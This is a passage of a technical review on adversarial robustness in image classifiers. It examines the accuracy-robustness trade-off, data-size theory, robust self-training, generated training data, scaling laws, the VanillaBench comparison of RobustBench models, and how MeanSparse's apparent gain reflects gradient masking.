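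The perturbation budget is very small, which helps explain the small increases in standard test error. On an image 224 pixels wide, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.25, spread evenly, changes each value by only about a sixth of an 8-bit intensity level.

In the same experiments, ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 73.6% when trained at a budget of 0.25 and 47.5% when trained at a budget of 3. The test budget appears to grow with the training budget, so the lower figure doesn't mean that training against larger changes made the network less robust. The caption specifies a test budget of 0.25 only for the ordinary networks, which have no training budget.

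A fair comparison of classifiers uses the same perturbation budget to test each one. MadryLab's software library *robustness* includes ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10. The lab trained these networks at several ℓ2 budgets and tested each network at all of them. The table gives their accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
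|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 95.3% | 92.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.25 | 7.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 62.1% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 20.7% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 18.1% |

The best training budget for a given opponent can differ from the opponent's budget. Against an opponent with a budget of 0.25, the network trained at 0.5 is slightly more robust than the one trained at 0.25, though it has 1.9 points less standard accuracy. If the opponent's budget is 0.5 or less, the network trained at 1 is worse than the one trained at 0.5 on both measures. Against an opponent with a budget of 1, the network trained at 1 has 12.4 points more robust accuracy than the one trained at 0.5, but 9.2 points less standard accuracy.

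The ImageNet networks in the library show the same pattern. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4 levels, training at 4 and training at 8 gave almost equal robust accuracy (33.4% and 33.0%), but standard accuracy was 62.4% when training at 4 and 47.9% when training at 8. MadryLab did not tune the training settings and expects tuning to add a few points of robust accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the opponent's budget has to weigh the accuracy lost by training at a larger budget against the risk of training at too small a one.

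### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can also lower standard test error. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp for this purpose in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. AdvProp treats adversarially altered images as additional training data and adds the loss on them to the loss on unaltered images, with both losses computed using the correct labels.

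AdvProp relies on a change to batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Xie and colleagues suspected that unaltered and altered images have different means and variances, so that statistics from a mixture suit neither. AdvProp therefore uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image and shares all the other layers between them. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for altered images.

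The table gives standard accuracy on ImageNet with a training budget of 4 levels. EfficientNet-B7 is a large network that was among the most accurate of its time.

| Network | Ordinary training | Both kinds of image, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

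With separate normalisation, adversarial examples raised the accuracy of every ResNet instead of lowering it. EfficientNet-B7 gained from them either way, and separate normalisation made little difference. The best training budget depended on network size. Among budgets from 1 to 4 levels, the smallest EfficientNet did best with 1 and EfficientNet-B7 with 4. A budget of 6 raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 slightly further, to 85.3%. AdvProp helped more on the damaged images of ImageNet-C, which have blur, noise and similar defects, reducing the error score of EfficientNet-B7 from 59.4 to 52.9.

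None of these results measures adversarial risk, since Xie and colleagues did not test the finished networks under attack. In effect, AdvProp trains two classifiers that share most of their weights but have separate normalisation layers, and the developer keeps the one for unaltered images. On those images, EfficientNet-B7 was 85.2% accurate with the layers for unaltered images and 83.3% accurate with the layers for adversarial images. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) argues that the two sets of layers serve two tasks, accuracy and robustness, rather than two kinds of image. On either view, a gain in standard accuracy from AdvProp is not evidence of lower adversarial risk.

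### Recent methods that claim to improve both measures

Even if a new method beats an older one on both measures at one setting, a better setting of the older method may match it. The new method moves the frontier only if it reaches a combination of standard and robust accuracy that no setting of the older methods reaches with the same network and data.

Robust Alignment, the method from Wang, Ye and colleagues, starts from an observation about images close to the decision boundary. They picked out correctly classified training images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget, less than 1 level. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's robustness but raised its standard accuracy. A likely reason is that the network had little chance of learning to resist the full 8 levels on them. The method has two parts:

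- It uses a smaller, fixed perturbation for images close to the boundary.
- It makes two random variants of each image, attacks both and blends the results. A penalty then pushes the prediction on the blend towards the same blend of the predictions on the two unattacked variants.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. Cons-AT is an earlier method that also compares attacked variants of an image. ReBAT, from *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, is a remedy for robust overfitting. The last row adds Robust Alignment to ReBAT.

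| Network | Method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
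| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with Robust Alignment | 82.76% | 51.65% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, Robust Alignment raised standard accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, the robust accuracy gain was 2.7 points. The method also seems to achieve a better trade-off than TRADES can reach by changing β. It has 4 points more standard accuracy than TRADES and slightly more robust accuracy, while in the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, reducing β enough to recover 3.5 points of standard accuracy lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points.

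Cons-AT had already made nearly all of that advance, though. Robust Alignment improves on it by 0.3 and 0.2 points, about as much as results varied between the three training runs. Combining Robust Alignment with ReBAT gives stronger evidence that the frontier moved slightly, with gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. Weight averaging alone still has higher standard accuracy on both datasets, so a developer who values standard accuracy more might prefer it.

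Wang, Ye and colleagues rank methods by the mean of standard and robust accuracy, which weights the two equally. This mean can rise even if the trade-off frontier doesn't move. In the TRADES sweep, changing β alone from 0.1 to 3 raises it from 58.9 to 66.7, a gain of 7.8 points. The combination with ReBAT raised it by 0.8 points.

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) introduces RPAT, which is meant to make the network's internal response change smoothly as the perturbation grows. RPAT scores 0.18 points higher than ReBAT in standard accuracy and 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack. The second difference amounts to three of the 10,000 test images, so these results don't establish a gain in robustness.

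The choice of baseline matters even more for SAFT, which starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, finds the 5% of parameters with the largest gradients under attack, and trains only those. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) compares SAFT with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small added matrices, and with adversarial training of all parameters. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, first standard and then under AutoAttack.

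| Network | LoRA | SAFT | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 79.5% / 38.6% | 82.6% / 41.6% | 85.0% / 41.2% |
| ViT-S | 75.6% / 35.0% | 78.1% / 38.5% | 83.1% / 40.5% |
| Swin-B | 67.3% / 29.9% | 67.4% / 33.2% | 72.0% / 35.9% |

SAFT beats LoRA on both measures with all three networks. Compared with full training, it is worse on both measures with ViT-S and Swin-B, while with ViT-B it loses 2.5 points of standard accuracy and gains 0.45 points of robust accuracy. It therefore improves the trade-off only among methods that train few parameters, which matters to developers with limited memory. Wang, Ding and Wang write that the two measures still conflict.

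*SORA*, which speeds up adversarial training by using one-step attacks, reports a similar kind of gain. On ImageNet-100, it beats another one-step method, N-FGSM, by 7.9 points in standard accuracy and 3.0 points in accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison doesn't show whether SORA also beats slower training with PGD.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports higher accuracy under a set of attacks, with a modest fall in standard accuracy. Testing whether such a method improves the trade-off, rather than just exchanging one measure for the other, would require comparing it with adversarial training or TRADES at several settings, including one with the same standard accuracy.

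## More training data: different effects on the two measures

More training data usually lowers standard test error, but its effect on adversarial risk depends on the training method. A data set large enough for low standard test error can be far too small for low adversarial risk. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple distribution where one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy.

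### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In this distribution, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from normal distributions with means yθ and standard deviation σ. The learner doesn't know θ, a vector with d entries. Its Euclidean length is √d, so the entries have a typical size of 1. The noise σ is a constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues train a linear classifier by flipping the signs of the inputs labelled −1, then using the average of all the inputs as the weights.

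Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 and σ = 6. After one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 6, so about 43% of the weights have the wrong sign. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary input because the classifier sums 10,000 features. An opponent with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can move every feature against the sign of its weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling.

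| Training examples | Standard error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 10% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | under 1% |

Five examples are still very few, but the number grows with the dimension. For budgets up to 0.25 that aren't extremely small, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number n of examples needed for low adversarial risk satisfies

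c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If d grew 10,000-fold, one example would still be enough for low standard error, but low adversarial risk would take roughly 100 times as many examples as before.

The upper limit comes from the averaging classifier, while the lower limit holds for every learning method. Let z be the best estimate of θ from the training examples. Given these examples, new positive inputs follow a normal distribution centred at z, and new negative inputs follow one centred at −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, an opponent can subtract z from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution given the training data, so on average no classifier does better than random guessing. When there are few examples and a lot of noise, the entries of z are small, so a small ε is enough.

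Someone who knew θ could build a classifier with almost no standard or adversarial errors at this budget. The conflict therefore disappears with enough data, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem.

The need for extra data also depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution in which every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for both measures. Linear classifiers can't round, and they still need about √d examples. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed to become robust. Rounding made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

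On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, its robust accuracy dropped by about 50 points to 47%, while its standard accuracy was 87%. The network therefore generalised much worse in robust accuracy than in standard accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. These results fit the theory, but they don't establish how many images CIFAR-10 would need. The square root of its 3,072 dimensions is only 55, and nobody knows the right constants for photographs.

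### A correct example that raises standard error

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this can reduce standard accuracy even when some classifier is right on all the altered inputs. They use linear regression and again measure error as the average squared difference from the true value.

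Suppose there are three features, and the true weights are θ* = (1, 0, t) for some number t. The features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first two have variances of 1 and 10. The training set has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with its correct value t.

1. This example fixes the third weight at t and says nothing about the other two. Among all the weights that fit it, the learner picks the list with the smallest ℓ2 length, (0, 0, t).
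2. Only the first weight is wrong, by 1. The standard error is 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1.
3. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest list that fits is (0.5, 0.5, t).
4. Both weights are now wrong by 0.5. The standard error is 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75.

The added example is correct, and the true weights fit it perfectly. The harm comes from the preference for the smallest weights, which splits the new information equally between two features, even though an error in the second feature's weight adds ten times as much to the standard error. In this example, the standard error rises whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's.

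Raghunathan and colleagues prove that added examples can't raise the standard error if all the variances are equal, since the preference then matches the way the error is measured. Added examples also can't raise it if the examples together determine every weight. For instance, adding the input (1, −1, 0) would set the first two weights to their true values and bring the error to zero. Too few examples can therefore cause a loss of standard accuracy that more examples would remove.

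A second example is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lies on the edges of the steps, along a straight line. Ordinary training on a few points gives that line, which has a small error. When altered copies of the points are added, the learner must also fit the flat part of the step around each point. The smoothest curve through all of them then stays flat beyond the last training point and misses the higher steps.

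### Opposite trends as labelled data grows

Raghunathan and colleagues trained neural networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. As their explanation predicts, the extra standard error caused by adversarial training shrank as the number of images grew. On the full set, with a budget of 1 level, the extra error was only half a point (94.15% standard accuracy, against 94.63% with standard training).

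Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. In their experiments, adversarial training raised standard accuracy when training images were few, and it did so more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet. They attribute this to the altered images serving as extra data that teach the network to ignore changes that don't matter. As they added training images, the benefit faded, and eventually adversarial training lowered standard accuracy.

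The experiments differ in at least four ways:

- **Images.** Tsipras and colleagues saw the clearest benefit on MNIST, which Raghunathan and colleagues did not test.
- **Budget.** Raghunathan and colleagues used ℓ∞ budgets of 1 and 2 levels. Tsipras and colleagues used a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, many of them larger.
- **Training loss.** Raghunathan and colleagues gave original and altered images equal weight. Tsipras and colleagues trained mainly on altered images alone.
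- **Network.** Raghunathan and colleagues used a wide residual network with 40 layers and kept the budget small so that it could fit nearly all the altered training images. Tsipras and colleagues used a smaller kind of residual network on CIFAR-10.

Tsipras and colleagues also tried the half-and-half loss on the full data sets. On CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, standard accuracy was 84.7%, about 5 points higher than with training on altered images alone, but robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%. The loss function therefore affects how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, though at 2 levels the difference was only half a point. The ℓ∞ budget also affects it. On the full MNIST set, adversarial training left standard accuracy at about 99.4% with a budget of 0.1 and lowered it to 97.4% with a budget of 0.3. Nobody varied these settings one at a time across data set sizes, so it's unclear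 which of them reverses the trend.

Both trends may be parts of one curve. According to Raghunathan and colleagues' summary of *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), the extra standard error of robust models first grows with more data, then shrinks and finally vanishes if the adversary is weak. If the adversary is strong enough to change the correct answer, some of the extra error remains even with unlimited data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that the gap between robust and standard models can widen as data grows. The evidence for the rise and fall in extra error comes from simulated data, so it only suggests a way to reconcile the two CIFAR-10 results.

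### Robust self-training

In the regression example, the learner went wrong because it didn't know that the second feature varies more than the first. Inputs without labels would reveal this. Robust self-training, a method that three research groups had proposed for lowering adversarial error, uses such inputs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Let this network label a large set of unlabelled images.
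3. Train a new network on both sets, using both the original images and versions altered by an attack.

In the regression example, the method considers only weights that fit both labelled inputs exactly, and picks the ones whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's. Changing the second weight moves those predictions more than changing the first, so the method makes most of the correction in the first. The first two weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the standard error falls to 0.09, compared with 2.75 for the shortest fit and 1 without the added example.

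Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with error-free labels and unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary fit it started from. They also prove that its adversarial error equals its standard error in this setting.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. All the networks in the table have the same design, and the errors under attack were measured with PGD using an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

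| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard error | Measured adversarial error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 4.8% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 3.6% | 99.7% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | No | 12.7% | 54.2% | 41.5% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 8.2% | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| TRADES | No | 16.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 10.3% | 36.9% | 26.6% |

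The same half-million images had very different effects depending on the training method. Adding them to ordinary self-training, which leaves out the altered images, lowered standard error by 1.2 points but left adversarial error at almost 100%. Adding them to robust self-training lowered both errors. With adversarial training, adversarial error fell by 12.7 points, of which 4.5 were standard error and 8.2 were boundary error.

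The method needs both kinds of loss on the unlabelled images. Another method uses these images only to make predictions stable under attack, without training the network to match any label. Its adversarial error was 43.5%, about one percentage point lower than that of TRADES without the extra images, but its standard error was slightly higher, at 16.8%.

Robust self-training did not eliminate the loss of standard accuracy at a budget of 8 levels. The better robust network had a standard error of 8.2%, more than twice the 3.6% of ordinary self-training on the same images. At a budget of 1 level, robust self-training reached 95.6% standard accuracy, a percentage point above ordinary training on labelled images alone, and raised robust accuracy from 85.6% to 88.7%. Part of the advantage over ordinary training may come from having more images.

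Unlabelled images can help because robustness depends partly on consistency. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the risk under attack much as TRADES does, into an accuracy part and a stability part that needs no labels. They prove that with enough unlabelled data, learning a robust classifier can be almost as easy as learning an accurate one. In the example with 10,000 features, for instance, a classifier trained on one labelled input labels new inputs with 99.7% accuracy, and averaging 100 inputs that it has labelled gives weights precise enough to resist the attack.

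Without adversarial training, larger data sets may still make networks more resistant to other kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They added visible geometric masks, noise and other objects, and used artistic versions of the classes. On average, the share of correct answers that these changes overturned fell by 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training images. The changes had no size limit and did not adapt to the model, so this share isn't an estimate of boundary error. The models trained on more images also tended to be larger, which accounts for some of the gain.

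### Generated images

Developers can also make new training images with a diffusion model. The most common recipe in recent work is to train the diffusion model on the same labelled images as the classifier, generate millions more images with it, and then train the classifier on the mixture with TRADES. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects CIFAR-10 results for this recipe under AutoAttack at 8 levels. The last row of the table comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width.

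| Generated images | Network | Standard error | Measured adversarial error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 15.38% | 44.73% | 29.35% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 8.57% | 36.04% | 27.47% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 7.56% | 32.69% | 25.13% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 6.75% | 29.31% | 22.56% |
| 300 million | WRN-94-16 | 6.32% | 26.29% | 19.97% |

Both measures improve in every row, but standard error falls more at first and boundary error falls more later. The first million images lowered standard error by 6.8 points and boundary error by only 1.9. From 1 million to 300 million, standard error fell by another 2.3 points and boundary error by 7.5. The networks and the length of training also change between rows, so the images don't explain all of the gains. The fairest comparison is between 1 million and 20 million images, which used the same network, although the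 second training run was three times as long. Doubling the training time with 1 million images lowered adversarial error by only 0.6 points, while the step to 20 million lowered it by 3.4.

More training data can lower adversarial risk under one norm and raise it under another. Huang and colleagues compared the same ImageNet networks with and without 4 million generated images, starting from pretrained weights in every case. The extra images raised the standard accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, by 2.5 points and its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels by 4.9 points. A vision transformer gained 0.9 and 3.3 points on the same measures, but its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, which was not used in training, fell from 53.3% to 50.8%.

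The diffusion model in this recipe was trained only on the original training images, so the gain must come from better use of those images. Huang and colleagues found a second way to use them. During adversarial training, they also push the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. Without any generated images, this raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. A vision transformer trained with this technique and 50 million generated images reached 95.1% standard accuracy and 72.0% robust accuracy.

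This standard accuracy equals that of Raghunathan and colleagues' ordinary network, which was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Robustness still comes with lower standard accuracy, however, because the best ordinary classifiers now reach almost 100% on CIFAR-10.

A well-chosen part of the extra data may improve robustness as much as all of it. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) selects unlabelled images by clustering their internal representations. In one experiment, 10% of the unlabelled images gave 86.3% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 86.0% for all of them. Selecting 10% to 20% of a million generated images also gave about the same robustness as the full million. The image counts in a table like the one above are therefore an imperfect measure of how much information the images add.

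### Scaling laws for adversarial training

To predict the return on further growth, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test loss with

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The other letters are fitted constants. More images shrink only the second term. A larger network shrinks only the first, and E remains however large both become. Poor image quality raises both B and E, so a larger supply of bad images can't fully make up for their quality.

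Image quality also affects how best to divide computing power between a larger network and more images. By one of the paper's three fitting methods, a developer with 100 times as much computing power and good images should use a network about 13 times as large and about 7 times as many images. With the poorest images, the network should be about 29 times as large, with only 3.5 times as many images. By the other two methods, network size and the number of images should grow at nearly the same rate when the images are good.

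They tested the predictions by training new networks. An earlier record network had 267 million parameters, a standard accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. With the same computing power, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 93.11% and 71.59%. The better balance between size and data raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points but hardly changed standard accuracy. Another network reached 93.27% and 71.7% without any real images in its own training set.

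The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for people on attacked images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends the curves to hundreds of millions of times the computing power of their largest run and assumes present training methods. The formula uses the combined TRADES loss, so it doesn't predict the two measures separately.

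### Patterns too faint for a robust classifier

Prach and Lampert construct a case in which the number of examples needed for robustness grows exponentially with the dimension, even though a perfect classifier exists. This sample-size result is more extreme than that of Schmidt and colleagues.

In one example, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an unknown table assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

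1. A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature is always right on unaltered inputs, and needs no training data.
2. An opponent with a tiny budget can set the last feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to know the table.
3. The table has 2²², or about 4.2 million, entries that follow no pattern. A training set of 50,000 examples reveals at most 1.2% of them.
4. On all other combinations the learner can only guess, so its robust accuracy is at most 50.6% on average.

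The exponential growth need not apply to photographs, which are far more regular than a random table, but Prach and Lampert found a similar division in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions in the space of pixel values ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the rest classified about 85% of test images correctly. A network trained on only the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variation, reached 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Both networks relied on patterns so faint that an opponent can easily overwrite them.

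The strongest components did not generalise well. The first 16 contain about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them classified only 43% of the test images correctly, even though it fitted at least 99% of the training images. Prach and Lampert then combined these 16 with the faint components after the first 512. Ordinary training on the combination gave 86% standard accuracy, while robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy on test images. In these images, a robust classifier can't use most of the patterns that generalise from 50,000 examples.

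They also measured how robustness grows with the amount of data, using 1-Lipschitz networks and an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 training images raised certified accuracy by about 5 points, with total computation held constant. More computation without more images helped much less. At that rate, going from 60% to 90% certified accuracy would take six doublings, or 64 times as many images. The true number is probably higher, because on MNIST, where certified accuracy is already high, each doubling adds less.

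## 186 adversarially trained models compared with ordinary ones

Papers on robust classifiers usually give the standard and robust accuracy of a new model, but seldom the accuracy of an ordinary model on the same task. A reader who sees a standard accuracy of 84% can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by two points or ten. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this difference for all 186 models in four sections of the RobustBench leaderboard. The robust models had lower standard accuracy on average in every comparison, by 3.5 to 29.5 percentage points.

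### Four tracks and four kinds of reference

The leaderboard sorts models into tracks, each with one set of images and one perturbation budget. Bunzel used the two CIFAR-10 tracks (ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, ℓ2 budget of 0.5), the CIFAR-100 track (8 levels) and the ImageNet track (4 levels). The models date from 2018 to 2024.

The gap depends heavily on which ordinary model serves as the reference. The first option is the best published model, which has an accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The second is the best model published by the year the robust model appeared. The third is the median published model, with 98.9%, 91.0% and 82.6% on the same datasets. Bunzel took these figures from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. The fourth is an ordinary model with the same architecture as the robust one. The table gives the average gap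 in percentage points.

| Track | Models | Best published | Best of the same year | Median published | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −9.48 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −24.34 | −17.47 |

Comparing models from the same year hardly changes the result, because ordinary models came close to their present records early. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy had already reached 99.4% in 2019.

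Adversarial training accounts for only part of the gap to the best published model, because the record holders have different architectures and many were trained on far more images. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra training data by using a label on the website, but the best ImageNet figure stayed at 91.0%. That is the score of CoCa, which was trained on billions of captioned images, so the label seems unreliable at the top of the list.

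Comparing models with the same architecture gives the closest estimate of how much adversarial training itself raises standard test error. To judge whether that increase is worth accepting, a developer also needs to know how much robust accuracy improves. Average robust accuracy is 76.4% on the ℓ2 track, 53.4% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 46.7% on ImageNet and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, while ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at these perturbation budgets. The average robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary one when an opponent attacks more than about 4%, 12%, 15% and 35% of the inputs, respectively.

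### How reliable the matched gaps are

Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from papers and software libraries without retraining any models, so the two models in a pair may differ in training time, data augmentation and training data as well as in adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data. For the ordinary ImageNet models, Bunzel chose the older of two sets of weights in the torchvision library, although the newer set comes from an improved training recipe. Both differences favour the robust models and make the gap look smaller.

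Controlled comparisons suggest the CIFAR-10 averages are nevertheless about right. When Mądry and colleagues trained one architecture both ordinarily and adversarially, standard accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points under the ℓ∞ budget. MadryLab's ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks differed by 4.5 points under the ℓ2 budget. The averages for exact architecture matches in Bunzel's data are 7.9 and 4.0 points.

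Only 90 of the 184 matches are exact. For the other 94, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the architecture and used that of a related architecture. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is matched with WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer layers and half the width. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but 28 of the 38 on CIFAR-100 are not. The remaining two models have no match.

The CIFAR-100 average also seems to contain an error. The most robust model in that track, a WideResNet-70-16, has a standard accuracy of 75.13% and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. That is the reference for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The largest gap in the track, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, because it is the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% accuracy of another WideResNet-70-16. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100.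 If that were the reference for all six WideResNet-70-16 models, the average gap would shrink from 17.5 to about 15.2 points. The ten exact matches, which avoid the problem, have an average gap of 13.96 points.

Bunzel reports two cases in which the robust model was slightly more accurate than its match, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing accuracy. The first relies on a related architecture, and 0.40 points is within sampling error on 10,000 images. The second may not involve a robust model, because RobustBench also lists an undefended ResNet-50 for comparison, and its 76.52% accuracy is exactly 0.39 points above the torchvision figure for that network. Elsewhere the paper mentions a third case, a 0.17-point lead on the ℓ2 track, again over a smaller network.

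Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model has a standard accuracy above 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.5%. The numbers here come from the tables.

The averages also mix old and new models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ average 93.65% standard accuracy, about 6 points above the average for the whole track, so a developer who picks a recent model can expect to lose less than 7.6 points. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models average 74.9%, still about 6 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

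### MeanSparse

The most robust model in each of Bunzel's four tracks uses MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, it has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks described earlier. Developers add MeanSparse to a network that has already had adversarial training:

1. For each internal feature, they record the average value over many images.
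2. They choose a band around that average.
3. When the finished network processes an image, it replaces every value inside the band with the average and leaves larger deviations alone.

With an average of 2.0 and a band of 0.3 either way, a value of 2.1 becomes 2.0, while 3.0 stays the same. Small deviations contribute little to the network's accuracy, but an opponent can add up the effects of many of them. Removing them should hurt the opponent more than the classifier. But a band that is too wide would also remove information the network needs.

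The same step can make a gradient-based attack fail, because the output is flat inside the band and the gradient there is zero, as with JPEG compression. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but it usually finds fewer mistakes on adversarially trained networks than PGD does.

A tester can get around the flat band with a method called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The image goes through the real network, but the gradient calculation replaces the flat step with a smooth one, for example by treating it as if it left the value unchanged. RobustBench invites such adapted attacks and shows the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each model. In April 2026, the CIFAR-100 leaderboard of RobustBench had these figures for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images, with and without MeanSparse:

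| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without MeanSparse | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| With MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add 2.1 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but it removes 0.4 points under the strongest attack known for each network. Among 10,000 images, later attacks found one more mistake for the plain network and 253 more for the network with MeanSparse, so the apparent gain was entirely gradient masking. The leaderboard ranks models by the last column, so the plain network is first and MeanSparse is second. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column, where MeanSparse is first.

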